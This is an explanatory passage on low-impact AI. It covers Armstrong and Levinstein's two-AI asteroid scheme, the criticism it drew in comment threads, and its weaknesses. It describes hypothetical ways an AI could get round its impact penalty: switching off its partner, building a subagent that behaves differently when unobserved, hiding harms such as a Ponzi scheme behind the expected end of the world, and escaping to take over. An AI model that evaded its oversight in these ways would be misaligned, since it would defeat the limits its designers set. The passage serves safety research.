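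Armstrong and Levinstein propose a way round this, in which each agent measures its impact assuming that the others fail. A single low-impact AI would not help to deflect the asteroid heading for Earth, so their example uses two, Alice and Bob. Alice's task is to output the correct x-coordinate for aiming the laser, and Bob's is to output the y-coordinate. Each AI's penalty is calculated as if the other were switched off.

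If Bob is off, the laser has no correct y-coordinate and misses, so Alice can give the correct x-coordinate without changing much. Bob reasons the same way about Alice. The laser therefore receives both correct coordinates and deflects the asteroid. The penalty still deters Alice from trying to escape and take over the world, because that would have a huge impact even with Bob off. Armstrong's post *high impact from low impact* describes a similar arrangement, in which each AI assumes that something will scramble the other's signal. He presented it as a way to get a large effect without exempting the AI's output.

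Alice doesn't need to hold a false belief about Bob. *Utility vs Probability* warns that false beliefs may be unstable, and suggests changing the utility instead. Alice's expected utility is

$$P(\text{Bob on})\,U_{\text{on}} + P(\text{Bob off})\,U_{\text{off}}$$

If the designer multiplies $U_{\text{on}}$ by zero, Alice's choices depend only on the worlds where Bob is off, even if Alice is 99.9% sure that Bob is on. The method requires that Alice can't affect whether Bob is on. Otherwise Alice would have a strong reason to switch Bob off, because Alice gets utility only when Bob is off.

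### Who puts the coordinates together?

The two AIs must not coordinate or even see each other. Armstrong and Levinstein say the arrangement fails if the AIs are robots that can move around and notice that the other is active. Each would have to act as if the other were off while watching it work, and its behaviour would probably become undefined.

Someone outside also has to divide the problem into halves that are each harmless alone, and then join them. In the asteroid example, whoever connects the two outputs to the laser has to know in advance that a laser with the right coordinates will save the Earth, because neither AI evaluates the combined result. If the correctly aimed beam would also destroy a space station, both AIs ignore the station, since each assumes that the beam will miss. Similarly, if two AIs each name one drug for a cure, and the drugs damage the liver only in combination,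 neither AI counts the damage.

One commenter under Armstrong's post objected that Alice must assign some probability to people finding the right y-coordinate another way. Suppose deflecting the asteroid counts as 1,000 units of impact and outputting the x-coordinate alone counts as 1. If the penalty uses expected impact and λ is 0.1, Alice will give the coordinate only if that probability is below 0.9%.

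Another commenter saw little use in the second AI, arguing that if designers can make an AI act as though something false were true, they don't need the trick with two coordinates, and if they can't, the AI will see through it. Someone in the thread defended the combination because reduced impact and a false assumption are each easier to specify than "deflect the meteor without undue impact".

One commenter raised a more worrying problem with measuring Alice's impact in worlds where the laser misses, because the asteroid would wipe out most long-term consequences in those worlds. The commenter imagined an AI running a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware, and selling only to people who wouldn't ask for their money back before the asteroid hit. The scheme looks harmless if the world is about to end, but the laser works and the investors survive. So assuming that the laser misses, which hides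 the intended effect, can also hide harmful effects that would come later.

In a discussion of the paper *link paper on reduced impact ideas*, a critic argued that an AI left to work out the physics for itself might choose an x-coordinate that influences the world in some unintended way. The critic added that if people had a formal model of the laser and asteroid, they could use a safer system that only does mathematics. A respondent said the example was meant to show how two uncoordinated AIs can minimise impact, not to propose a way to deflect asteroids.

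Armstrong and Levinstein also worried about the reverse case, in which a series of low-impact AIs together have a large, unwanted impact. They suggest making the AIs indifferent to one another's existence and outputs, but say this patches one problem and doesn't guarantee that there are no others. Indifference could remove an AI's reason to leave work for another to finish, but it wouldn't stop 1,000 AIs from each adding a side effect of 0.01.

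### Agents that create other agents

Armstrong's follow-up, *high impact from low impact continued*, describes what he calls a critical flaw in the two-AI proposal. Instead of giving the x-coordinate directly, Alice could build a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. Bob is actually on, and Alice's penalty covers only the case where he is off, so the robot could do anything.

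Armstrong offers a tentative repair. Alice can't predict every situation the robot will meet, so a robot that is safe with Bob off is probably safe in general, as long as it behaves the same way with Bob on. The designer could therefore add a third term to Alice's utility, alongside the task and the penalty. This term would require that a hypothetical superintelligence watching Alice's output couldn't work out that Bob's status mattered. He says the idea still has flaws.

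Armstrong and Levinstein ran into the same problem when they considered letting the AIs act more freely. An AI might learn a general concept of low impact from the worlds where the other AI is off, and pass it to a subagent that works in the real world. But the rule "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" also fits everything the AI has learned. This rule looks artificial, but they found no easy way to exclude rules like it.

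An agent can also get round a single-agent penalty that limits its own power by building a helper it doesn't control. Naiff and Goel report that a penalty for losing ability still works, because the agent is penalized for its own losses even if it has a helper. But they add that an agent with enough power can make large changes and still keep its options open, which weakens reachability penalties too.

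When a designer splits a project into errands, a single errand can therefore include the rest of the project. If building a helper adds little to the first agent's measured impact, the agent can accept the errand of building one at λ = 0.1, and the helper can do the other 999 errands with no penalty.
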